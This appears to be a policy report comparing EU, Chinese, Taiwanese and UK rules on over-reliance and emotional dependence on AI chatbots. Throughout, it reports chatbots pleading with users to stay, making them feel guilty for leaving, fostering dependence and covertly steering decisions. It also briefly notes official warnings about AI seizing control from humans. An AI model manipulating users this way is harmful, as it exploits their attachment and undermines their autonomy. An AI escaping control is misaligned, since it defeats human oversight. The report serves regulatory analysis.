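Over-reliance and emotional dependence are not among the four systemic risks the code names. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include risks to public mental health. A developer that found widespread dependence among its users could address it as a risk of that kind. Over-reliance at work fits less well, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people also defer to simple software. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose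 models, including by fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Two proposals that go further

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would come much closer to regulating attachment. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and assess the risks before release. All but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring the risks afterwards. A chatbot could not draw on a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen,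 the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the proposal as a way to prevent chatbots from acting as human friends to minors.

Roeingh thinks the memory rule could do harm as well as good, since a chatbot that does not retain past conversations may miss a child's earlier mention of suicide. The safety exception exists for this reason. He also notes that companies would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency, although the boundary is unclear. This would be a new duty, because the AI Act does not require anyone to make such a prediction about a companion. Adults might also benefit if they used a service open to children, but the company could instead exclude minors and keep the features for everyone else.

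The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would protect adults directly. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to every business that deals with consumers, so it would cover the chatbot company but not the hospital's use of the triage tool. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it does not require significant harm, so it would be considerably easier to breach.

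The proposed Digital Fairness Act treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) regard this as a useful clarification of existing law in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could then object to a chatbot's pleas for a user to stay even if they only prolonged the conversation and the user paid nothing more. A new blacklist also bans ten deceptive practices outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This ban might well cover a chatbot that begged a user to stay every time he said goodnight.

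Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it names autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Two days before publication, Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported that a leaked draft contained specific provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The Act would therefore probably cover companion products, but the main remedy for such features is an off switch. This makes sense for autoplay, because a video service works well without it, but the simulated relationship is most of what a companion's customers pay for, and those who most need to switch it off may be the least willing to.

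The Commission rejected turning such features off by default for everyone, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is unconvinced. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. But people who answer public consultations are not a representative sample, and the figure covers only those who already wanted the EU to act. Her stronger argument is that enjoying a service does not show that a person wants its maker to keep testing ways to keep them using it longer than they intended.

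Loneliness might count for more under this proposal than under the AI Act. When judging whether a practice is unfair, authorities could consider a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can arise from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age. The threshold is still high, since someone can be lonely enough to spend their evenings with a chatbot and still have sound judgement about what they are buying.

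The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Until then, an adult who believes a companion chatbot has manipulated them has to rely on the AI Act's ban or on existing consumer law. Consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, has not stopped it from spreading.

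## China's rules on emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services, which cover companion chatbots, have been in force since 15 July 2026. They forbid companies to induce emotional dependence in users of any age and require companies to respond when they see signs of dependence.

The argument for such a law begins with how companies build these products. According to Xin Yanyan's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), developers give a language model a persona, then use memory of past conversations and training on feedback to keep its personality consistent. The resulting companion is always available and rarely disagrees. Xin thinks people who spend long enough with one may become less able to reflect on themselves, and cites foreign research in which chatbots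 made users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation. If a company can foresee that some customers will become dependent on such a product, it is reasonable to expect the company to take precautions.

The Chinese argument also includes harm to people other than the user. When the lonely man stops answering his sister's calls, she loses his company too, and if millions of people withdraw this way, the harm becomes social. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The figure is worrying, but it does not show that AI caused the reluctance, since children who are already unhappy may be more drawn to chatbots. Because the survey covered only minors, it is also weak support for rules that cover adults.

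China already makes technology companies responsible for preventing compulsive use. It restricts how long minors can play video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). A 2023 regulation on generative AI called for action against addiction but gave no details.

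The government supports AI companionship in principle. A State Council policy calls for faster development of companion AI, and Article 6 of the Measures encourages companion services for elderly people. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, who hopes such services will help build a "warmer" intelligent society. The state therefore wants AI to comfort people without making them dependent, and leaves companies to work out how.

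### Two versions of the safety framework

Official concern about AI companions developed quickly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, does not list human-like interaction as a risk. It mentions addiction only in its advice to the general public, which tells users to consider AI's effects on minors and "prevent addiction and excessive use". It gives providers the broader task of preventing harm to users' mental and physical health.

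Version 1.0 is more useful to the triage nurses. It advises users in key sectors, including health, to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, to record when people reject an AI decision, and to analyse the disagreements. A hospital that followed this advice would know how often its nurses overruled the tool and could check whether they were right.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, adds a category of "derivative" risks, meaning the wider social and environmental effects of AI. These now include addiction to human-like products. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Version 2.0's warning that such products "can lead users to form emotional dependence", which then shapes their behaviour. Version 2.0 also adds a concern about independent learning and research. Version 1.0 noted only that AI might change traditional views of education, but Version 2.0 warns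 that reliance on AI could leave people less able to learn and create for themselves, a form of deskilling.

Both versions of the framework warn that AI might escape human control. The first mentions systems "attempting to seize control from humans", and the second adds that sudden leaps in intelligence could cause this. Version 2.0 also lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. But its emergency shut-offs would not help a lonely person who depends on a chatbot, because he can already switch it off and does not want to.

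According to Sheehan and Singer, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped TC260 and the emergency response centre write version 2.0, so some of the firms that build these products helped describe their risks. Neither version is binding, but version 2.0 sets out five levels of risk, based on how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expects this grading to lead to new national and sector standards.

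### What the Measures require

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer sustained emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research and other services that do not involve such interaction. The Measures cover the companion chatbot but not the triage tool. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. It is clearly not a companion service for someone who asks it for recipes, but it may be one, whatever the company calls it, for someone who confides in it every night.

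Article 8(5) contains the central ban. In the translation by Geopolitechs, a single clause covers pandering to users, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their relationships with real people. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company must do all of these things to break the rule or only one. If it must do all of them, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot had damaged a user's relationships.

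Article 8(6) prohibits using emotional manipulation or other means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions, where this harms their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, it does not require significant harm. If the chatbot's pleading messages led the man to pay for another month, the fee alone might be enough harm.

Article 10 bars companies from making it an objective of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. An objective is hard to prove, because a company can say it only wanted to keep its customers. The ban in Article 8 is more useful then, because it covers what the company did, whatever its aim. Article 10 also requires companies to be capable of warning users about over-dependence and of "guiding emotional boundaries", a phrase the Measures do not explain.

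Under Article 13, if users show extreme emotions, the company must promptly generate soothing content and encourage them to seek help. If they clearly say that they intend to harm themselves, or face a major financial loss, the company must provide assistance and contact their guardian or emergency contact. The twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require companies only to refer users to help.

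The strictest rules, in Article 14, protect minors. Companies may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, even if their parents agree, and need a guardian's consent to offer any other companion service to children under 14. They must also try to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, and must let anyone they misidentify appeal. Guardians can block particular characters, limit spending and see an overview of the child's use.

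Article 18 requires companies to tell every user that they are dealing with AI and to give two further kinds of reminder. When a company finds signs of over-dependence or addiction, it must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that AI generates the content. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user how long they have spent. The two-hour rule is easy to apply but would miss someone who talks for 90 minutes four times a day. California requires a similar reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors.

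Article 19 gives a lonely user his most practical protection. When he asks to leave, whether by button, voice or keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct him by continuing the interaction. A chatbot that responded to every goodbye by pleading with him to stay would probably break this rule even in their first conversation, and a regulator would not have to prove that he was dependent or had lost money.

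Under Article 22, companies must carry out a security assessment when they launch a companion service, change it substantially, or pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They submit the report to the provincial cyberspace administration, which reviews these reports every year. Article 23 lists what the assessment should focus on, including training data, emergency responses, complaints, protections for minors and elderly people, and users' numbers, ages and time spent on the service. The list does not include how many users show signs of dependence or whether the pop-ups help them, so a company could produce a thorough assessment without finding out how often the harm named in Article 8 occurs.

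### How the draft changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until late January. The final text is narrower in scope but stricter in several respects.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services offering "emotional interaction" | Only those offering sustained emotional interaction, with named exclusions |
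| Inducing dependence | Forbidden as a design objective | Forbidden as an objective and as conduct |
| Detecting dependence | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Be able to warn of over-dependence, and respond to signs of it |
| Clear risk of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | The company intervenes, but no human has to take over |
| Virtual partners for minors | No specific ban; guardian's consent for companion services | Banned |
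| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No ban, but a duty to warn of safety risks |
| After two hours | Prompt to take a break | Reminder of time spent |
| Training models on users' conversations | Separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines in the text itself | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Some of these changes address specific criticisms. Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, had warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The final Measures also omit a provision that would have let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected to it, giving the example of a 16-year-old who loses years of conversations with a trusted companion because a parent emails the company.

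The change in scope probably mattered most to the industry. Almost any chatbot can imitate human conversation and respond to emotion, so the draft could have covered nearly all of them, including work assistants. Its rule on training data would then have been very expensive, because Chinese companies generally train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would put this burden on every chatbot, because doing so would likely damage China's competitiveness in AI.

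One alternative was to regulate particular conversations instead of products. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed treating a dialogue as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, a dialogue with a customer-service bot that detected anger and softened its replies would qualify, although hardly anyone becomes attached to such a bot. The final text avoids this result by requiring sustained interaction and naming exclusions. Geopolitechs interprets this as an effort to focus on services that could create long-term attachment or replace real relationships. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an outside analyst, not the CAC.

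### Penalties and withdrawn products

If another law already sets a penalty, regulators apply that law. Otherwise, under Article 30, they can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000 at most) if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

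These fines are trivial for a large technology company. Losing new customers, or the whole service, is a much greater threat. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings, and refuse or remove those that break the rules. A small developer could therefore lose access to customers without being fined.

The clearest effects on products came before the Measures took effect. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents, and Xinhua reports that Yuanbao also suspended its agent features. All three are widely used AI platforms rather than specialist companion apps, so the rules affected mainstream products despite their narrower scope. A company that lets users create characters cannot easily predict which ones will act as virtual partners, and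 may find it cheaper to withdraw the feature than to supervise it.

The withdrawals show that companies took the rules seriously, but not that users are better off. A person who loses a favourite character may spend more time with friends or move to another app. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should explore how to support people seeking social comfort instead of addressing AI misuse only on the surface. Xin traces much of the demand to stress and disappointment in young people's relationships, which the Measures cannot remove.

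### Definitions, surveillance and political control

The Measures do not define dependence, over-dependence or addiction, so each company must decide whether a man who talks to his chatbot every evening but still sees his friends on Saturdays needs a warning. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that key concepts need better definitions and that the criteria for vulnerable groups are too simple. They would add a user's mental state to those criteria, which would help lonely adults who are not covered by the special protections for minors and elderly people.

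China often writes a general regulation first and leaves the details to technical standards. For generative AI, TC260 specified how to test training data and model outputs some months after the regulation appeared. It also invited proposals for a companion-service standard while the CAC was still revising the draft rules. Standards could help decide which services count as emotional. Dependence is harder to standardise, because the best evidence of it, such as neglected friendships or lost sleep, is mostly outside the chat. Standard-writers may measure hours of use instead, which are easy to count but a poor guide to harm.

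Better detection would also require companies to examine very private conversations. The final text eases this problem by dropping the explicit duty to assess each user's emotions and dependence. It also requires encryption and restricts sharing data with third parties. Defenders can add that a chatbot company already has to process the man's messages to answer them. But searching those messages for signs of weakness is a further use of them, and it would let the company identify when he is most attached and therefore most likely to pay. He may also confide less if he knows that a remark could prompt a call to his sister. Xin accepts that regulators have yet to settle how far platforms should intervene, and calls balancing autonomy and protection a continuing problem.

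The objection is more serious because the same law restricts political and religious speech. Article 8 bans content that endangers national security or "runs counter to the core socialist values", as well as "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for histories that challenge its own. Article 11 requires training data to conform to the same values. Companies must keep network logs and cooperate with inspections, and the CAC coordinates enforcement of both the political rules and the dependence rules. Someone who tells an AI companion about religious doubts or anger at an official has reason to worry about who might read the conversation.

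Supporters can reply that China already imposed political controls on generative AI, so removing the dependence rules would not let chatbots discuss politics freely. Singer and Sheehan see the draft as a significant expansion beyond content control into wider social harms. Another country could also adopt the rule on easy exit without the political bans, since each works without the other. Users in China are subject to both, however, and a system built to detect loneliness could also record what they say about the government.

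## Taiwan's two risk types for ministries to assess

Article 4 of Taiwan's AI Basic Act sets seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI. Under one of them, human autonomy (人類自主), AI should support people's autonomy, respect their fundamental rights and allow human oversight. The Act does not define autonomy, but the principle has some legal force. Under Article 11, when rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials should favour new technology only if doing so is consistent with Article 4.

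The principle is broad enough to serve very different purposes. In September 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, head of the National Science and Technology Council, invoked it amid an American debate about whether AI threatens human survival, according to 台灣大紀元's *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主* (2026). While the Act was still a draft, the Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?* questioned whether it had any human-centred vision.

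Under Article 16, the Ministry of Digital Affairs supplies a shared classification of risks, and each ministry or regulator uses it to write rules for its own sector. The argument for this arrangement is that officials who already regulate hospitals know more about triage than the drafters of a general AI law would. They could write a rule on checking AI rankings of patients that allows for crowded waiting rooms, and a financial regulator could write a different rule for investment advice. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' web page *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, which predates the Act's final text, describes the classification as a "common language" for ministries. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends the Act, which has only 20 articles, to other countries in the region.

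### Four steps and 20 risks

The AI risk framework from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs took effect on 7 July 2026, according to 中央社's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026). The framework lists 20 subtypes of risk: eight technical and design flaws, six problems that arise in operation or between people and AI, and six effects on society and the environment.

Each authority follows four steps: inventory, identify, assess and respond. For the triage tool, health officials would first record what it does, what technology it uses and whom it affects. They would then check it against all 20 subtypes. Next, they would assess whether each risk they found could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment, taking account of disadvantaged groups. Finally, they would judge how well existing rules deal with the risk, plan measures to fill any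 gaps and note whether those measures might hold back innovation. Officials assess each use separately, so a tool that summarises patients' records would need its own assessment even if it ran on the same model.

An official who cannot tell whether the harm would be serious can tick "hard to judge" (尚難判斷). The authority must then monitor the use continuously, collect data and stakeholders' views, and reassess it at the next inventory. This is the closest the framework comes to requiring anyone to measure over-reliance or emotional dependence. It could be useful for companion chatbots, since officials have good reason to be unsure about them, but the ministry in charge would have to decide for itself what to measure.

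### B1, B2 and the MIT categories

Subtype B1, over-reliance and unsafe use (過度依賴與不安全使用), covers both unchecked use of AI advice in critical settings, such as medicine, law and finance, and emotional dependence on AI. According to the framework, both reduce users' capacity for independent judgement and create a risk of poor decisions.

B2, loss of human autonomy (喪失人類自主性), applies when people entrust important decisions to AI, or when AI makes its own decisions that affect human control. People may then lose the ability to judge independently.

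The two subtypes are hard to distinguish because both lead to weaker judgement. B1 applies when nurses confirm every ranking without checking it, while B2 applies when a hospital lets the tool order the queue by itself. If the nurses never disagree with the tool, both arrangements produce the same queue.

B1 also covers emotional dependence narrowly. It mentions the user's judgement and decisions, but not the harm to a lonely adult's relationships or health.

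Both subtypes closely resemble categories in the AI Risk Repository, a database and taxonomy of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT's category 5.1 shares the name "overreliance and unsafe use" with Taiwan's subtype and also combines misplaced trust with emotional dependence. Category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", starts from delegation, as B2 does.

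| | Taiwan's framework | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Unchecked advice in critical settings | Trust beyond what the system can actually do |
| Emotional side | Emotional dependence that weakens judgement | Treating AI as human; emotional dependence; withdrawal from other people; distress |
| Decisions people hand over | Important ones | Key ones, though the discussion also mentions everyday ones, such as what to eat |
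| AI's own decisions | Included if they affect human control | Included if they diminish human control and autonomy |

The differences matter most for the lonely adult. MIT's account includes his withdrawal from friends, which B1 leaves out. If he lets the chatbot choose his meals, then his purchases and eventually his job, MIT's discussion of category 5.2 covers every step. B2 mentions only important decisions, so it may not apply until he lets the chatbot choose his job.

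The ministry's earlier wording was closer to MIT's. In a questionnaire for experts, reproduced in the ministry's report on AI's effects on children, *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (數位發展部, 2026), over-reliance included mistaking AI for something with real feelings, and loss of autonomy included losing control of the direction of one's life. The July framework dropped both ideas and added the references to medicine, law and finance. These changes probably make B1 easier for a sector regulator to apply, but less useful for assessing a companion chatbot.

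MIT's grouping may also explain why one subtype covers both the nurses and the lonely adult. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also puts both kinds of case under category 5.1. It quotes advice about doctors who accept incorrect AI output and a policy from the software company SAP that AI should not encourage users' affection.

### The examples of serious harm

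An appendix to the framework illustrates what serious harm might look like for each subtype. These are its entries for B1 and B2.

| What the harm affects | B1: over-reliance and unsafe use | B2: loss of human autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Strategic failure after people blindly follow AI advice on critical decisions | No example |
| Fundamental rights | No example | AI steers or restricts people's votes, medical choices or major financial decisions without their informed consent |
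| Safety of life | Automated medical decisions delay emergency treatment | No example |
| Property | No example | No example |
| Social order | Society becomes less able to respond and cope by itself | No example |
| Environment | No example | No example |

The medical example fits the triage tool almost exactly, because if the tool ranks a patient's heart attack too low and nobody checks, the patient will wait too long. The example about society is a form of deskilling. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that used MIT's categories, one anonymous expert said over-reliance develops silently and becomes extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. That is a reason to act early, although it is one person's opinion.

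None of B1's examples involves emotional dependence. Nor is there one about money, even though the definition mentions finance.

The ministry defines B2 in terms of delegation but illustrates it with covert steering. The questionnaire used a third kind of example, in which schools, employers and government bodies let AI grade work, screen job applicants or decide on benefits without human review. The people affected in those cases are not the ones who chose to delegate. A ministry could reasonably read B2 in any of these ways, and each reading would call for very different remedies.

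Covert influence also appears elsewhere in the framework. Subtype A4, on dangerous capabilities, includes deception and manipulation, and one example under security flaws is a system that influences users' judgement without their knowledge. If a company designed its chatbot to plead with customers who try to leave, one official might record this under A4 and another under B2.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warns that the examples are illustrative, do not describe real situations in Taiwan and do not replace case-by-case judgement. A ministry could therefore still find that emotional dependence causes serious harm, but it would have to argue this without an official example like the one for the triage tool.

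### Judging the risk before the safeguards

Officials must judge how serious a risk is by looking only at the AI use itself, ignoring existing laws, administrative measures and technical safeguards. Possible harm counts even if none has occurred. Officials consider those protections in the final step, when they decide what more to do.

This rule is especially useful for over-reliance, because the usual safeguard is a human check. Under it, a vendor could not call its triage tool low-risk just because a nurse confirms every ranking. That argument is weak because an algorithm's flag can almost settle a case even when a person formally makes the final decision, as experts observed in 數位發展部's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), the ministry's report on human rights. The experts ranked unchecked reliance on AI fifth among 18 human-rights scenarios, and decisions without human review or a channel for complaints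 sixth.

The rule could make too many uses high-risk, since almost any medical software could contribute to a death if nobody checked it. Officials can also find it hard to separate a product from its safeguards. For example, the triage screen might make the nurse enter her own ranking before it shows the tool's. Officials could treat that step as a technical safeguard, which they must ignore, or as part of how the tool works, which they must consider.

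### What follows from a high-risk finding

An AI use is high-risk if it could cause serious harm. The ministry responsible must then require businesses to display precautions or warnings. It must also clarify who is liable and under what conditions, and establish a system of redress, compensation or insurance. The AI Basic Act exempts research from the liability and redress provisions until developers test it in real conditions or use it in a product or service.

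These measures would help a patient injured by bad triage get compensation, but would do less to prevent the injury. A warning might remind nurses to check, though they may soon stop noticing it. The measures that apply automatically do not include human oversight, which the EU requires for high-risk systems.

A ministry can go further, for example by requiring advance review, impact assessments, independent audits or event logs. It must restrict or ban a use that could cause harms listed in the Act, such as harm to life or national security, if current technology cannot control the risk effectively.

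Ministries must also weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI, including missed opportunities and weaker services. This instruction appears among the possible responses, so it should affect which measures a ministry chooses, not whether a use is high-risk. In the earlier triage example, replacing the tool with unaided nurses would have a serious drawback, since it would lead to five more wrong rankings per hundred patients.

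The instruction also offers some protection against algorithmic aversion, which the framework does not list as a risk. However, ministries may find some harms much easier to count than others. A hospital can report a longer queue immediately, but it may take years to discover that its nurses have lost skill.

### What the report on children found

Taiwan's legislature requested the ministry's report on children when it passed the Act in December 2025. For this report, 38 experts and agency representatives scored 18 scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and the ministry multiplied the two averages. Children's over-reliance on chatbots came seventh, with 15.58 out of 25. The respondents considered it more likely than most other scenarios but gave it a moderate score for impact, which left it just outside the six the ministry marked for priority.

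Manipulation or deception by AI came fifth, scoring 16.33. The ministry's examples were companion products that improperly influence children's emotions and judgement, or fail to detect that a child is in crisis. Respondents were slightly more worried about companion products' effects on children than about children's reliance on chatbots, but a gap of 0.75 means little in a survey this small.

The report also cites a 2025 survey by the Child Welfare League Foundation of teenagers who were in distress and had sought help. Among them, 46.5% tended to turn to generative AI to express their feelings, compared with 41.1% who went to school counsellors and 30.4% who went to mental health professionals. Confiding in chatbots was therefore common in this group, but the figures don't establish that the teenagers were dependent on them or would otherwise have spoken to a counsellor. Some experts thought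 a chatbot could give socially struggling children an initial emotional buffer, while others doubted that it would respond properly to a child at risk of suicide.

The experts suggested including companion chatbots for children in future regulation and considering limits on algorithms that maximise children's engagement. The ministry stresses that these suggestions are not government policy. It acknowledges that it had little time to hear from children or their carers, and that the scores reflect experts' perceptions of risk rather than its actual level.

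Adults' attachment to chatbots received less attention. The over-reliance scenario in the human-rights report covered people who act on AI answers about matters such as investment or health without checking them. A lonely adult would fit this scenario only if he took that kind of advice from his chatbot.

### Which ministries have acted

Ministries have until January 2028 to write their rules, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). None appears to have issued binding rules based on the framework as of early December 2026.

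The closest is guidance on AI at work from the digital and labour ministries. On 6 October the deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, expected them to publish it that month (林, 2026, *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫*). It is unclear whether they did. The guidance would cover recruitment, appraisal, staff monitoring and selection for dismissal, and would set out principles without penalties. The labour ministry had described it as a response to discrimination and a lack of transparency, so it may not do much to address managers who accept an AI system's list of candidates unchecked.

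Two other authorities issued guidance shortly before the framework appeared. The technology news site iThome reported in June that the health ministry had published guidance on six risks of generative AI in medicine. On 10 June, the broadcasting regulator issued advice on AI in news, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). The advice asks broadcasters to have people check AI material and keep records of those checks. A hospital would need similar records to find out whether its nurses were reviewing the tool's rankings.

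The triage tool clearly falls to the health ministry. It is less clear which ministry is responsible for a companion chatbot for adults, because it is not obviously a medical, educational or financial service, and the Act does not name an authority for it. A ministry would have to accept responsibility for the chatbot before anyone could assess whether the lonely adult using it is at risk.

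## The United Kingdom, Singapore, South Korea and Japan

Like Taiwan, the UK divides responsibility for AI among existing authorities, so it also risks leaving some products without a regulator. But UK regulators, unlike Taiwan's, can already act under laws they enforce. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that existing regulation covers AI sector by sector. Narayan also asked members to point out any gaps on chatbots.

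One argument for this approach, as in Taiwan, is that existing authorities already know their fields. The other is that the state should understand a harm before it legislates. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". Caution is reasonable with emotional dependence, which China's law restricts without defining. The drawback is that people harmed by a product in the meantime have to wait, and a government can always say that it needs more research.

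### Why there is no AI bill

The UK had no general AI bill as of early December 2026. The King's Speech in May, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not mention one, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on the most advanced models. He was concerned that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees and thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

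Reynolds was talking about testing powerful models before release. His argument is much weaker for companion chatbots, because a company that wants British subscribers is unlikely to leave over a rule requiring it to let them log off easily. The government seems to accept this, since two days later it proposed new duties for chatbots, with large fines.

### The Information Commissioner and meaningful human involvement

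The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces the UK rule that comes closest to addressing over-reliance at work. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Extra duties apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

Over-reliance can therefore change a decision's legal status. If the triage nurses confirm every ranking without looking, the hospital may be making solely automated decisions. A patient's place in an emergency queue would probably count as significant. The hospital would then have to tell patients about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they asked. Because the tool uses health data, the hospital would also have to meet stricter conditions, such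 as obtaining explicit consent. These safeguards suit a refused loan better than triage, since a patient with chest pain has little time to contest a decision.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. This could reduce sham reviews, because an employer who kept a reviewer mainly to avoid the old prohibition can now automate openly. But an organisation can still avoid the safeguards by having a reviewer, so some organisations will be tempted to keep a reviewer who does very little.

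*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO has been consulting since March on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

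The statutory test concerns whether a person took part in a decision, regardless of whether they were right. A nurse who studies each patient but still defers to the tool's errors would satisfy it while showing automation bias. The test also rarely applies to companion chatbots, which talk to lonely adults but seldom make formal decisions about them.

### Ofcom and the chatbots outside its powers

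Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with one another. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The law firm CMS gives the companion app Replika as an example of a service the Act may not cover.

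The lonely adult's chatbot is therefore probably unregulated under this Act, while a general-purpose assistant that searches the web is covered. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that general-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses of AI. Many people who confide in AI may therefore be using a service that Ofcom can regulate. But the Act's duties concern illegal content and content that harms children, so they would not help an adult whose only company was his assistant.

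Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users made with its chatbot, Grok, but because of this gap it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Two Acts that became law in April 2026 have since given ministers powers to extend the rules (Stephenson Harwood, *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*). On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use one of these powers (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Ofcom could fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

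The department notes that chatbots talk to one person "in private, often for hours at a time", which makes harm hard to spot. Yet its proposal covers only illegal content, such as messages encouraging suicide. It would not cover messages pleading with a user not to log off, which are legal under content rules. General consumer law against misleading or aggressive practices might apply to those messages, but not to an attachment that nobody exploited.

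The UK government has gone further for children. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to a public consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promises compulsory breaks from chatbots for everyone under 18, partly to guard against "the risks of attachment". The government also plans to set a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that act as a "romantic companion", according to Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed*.

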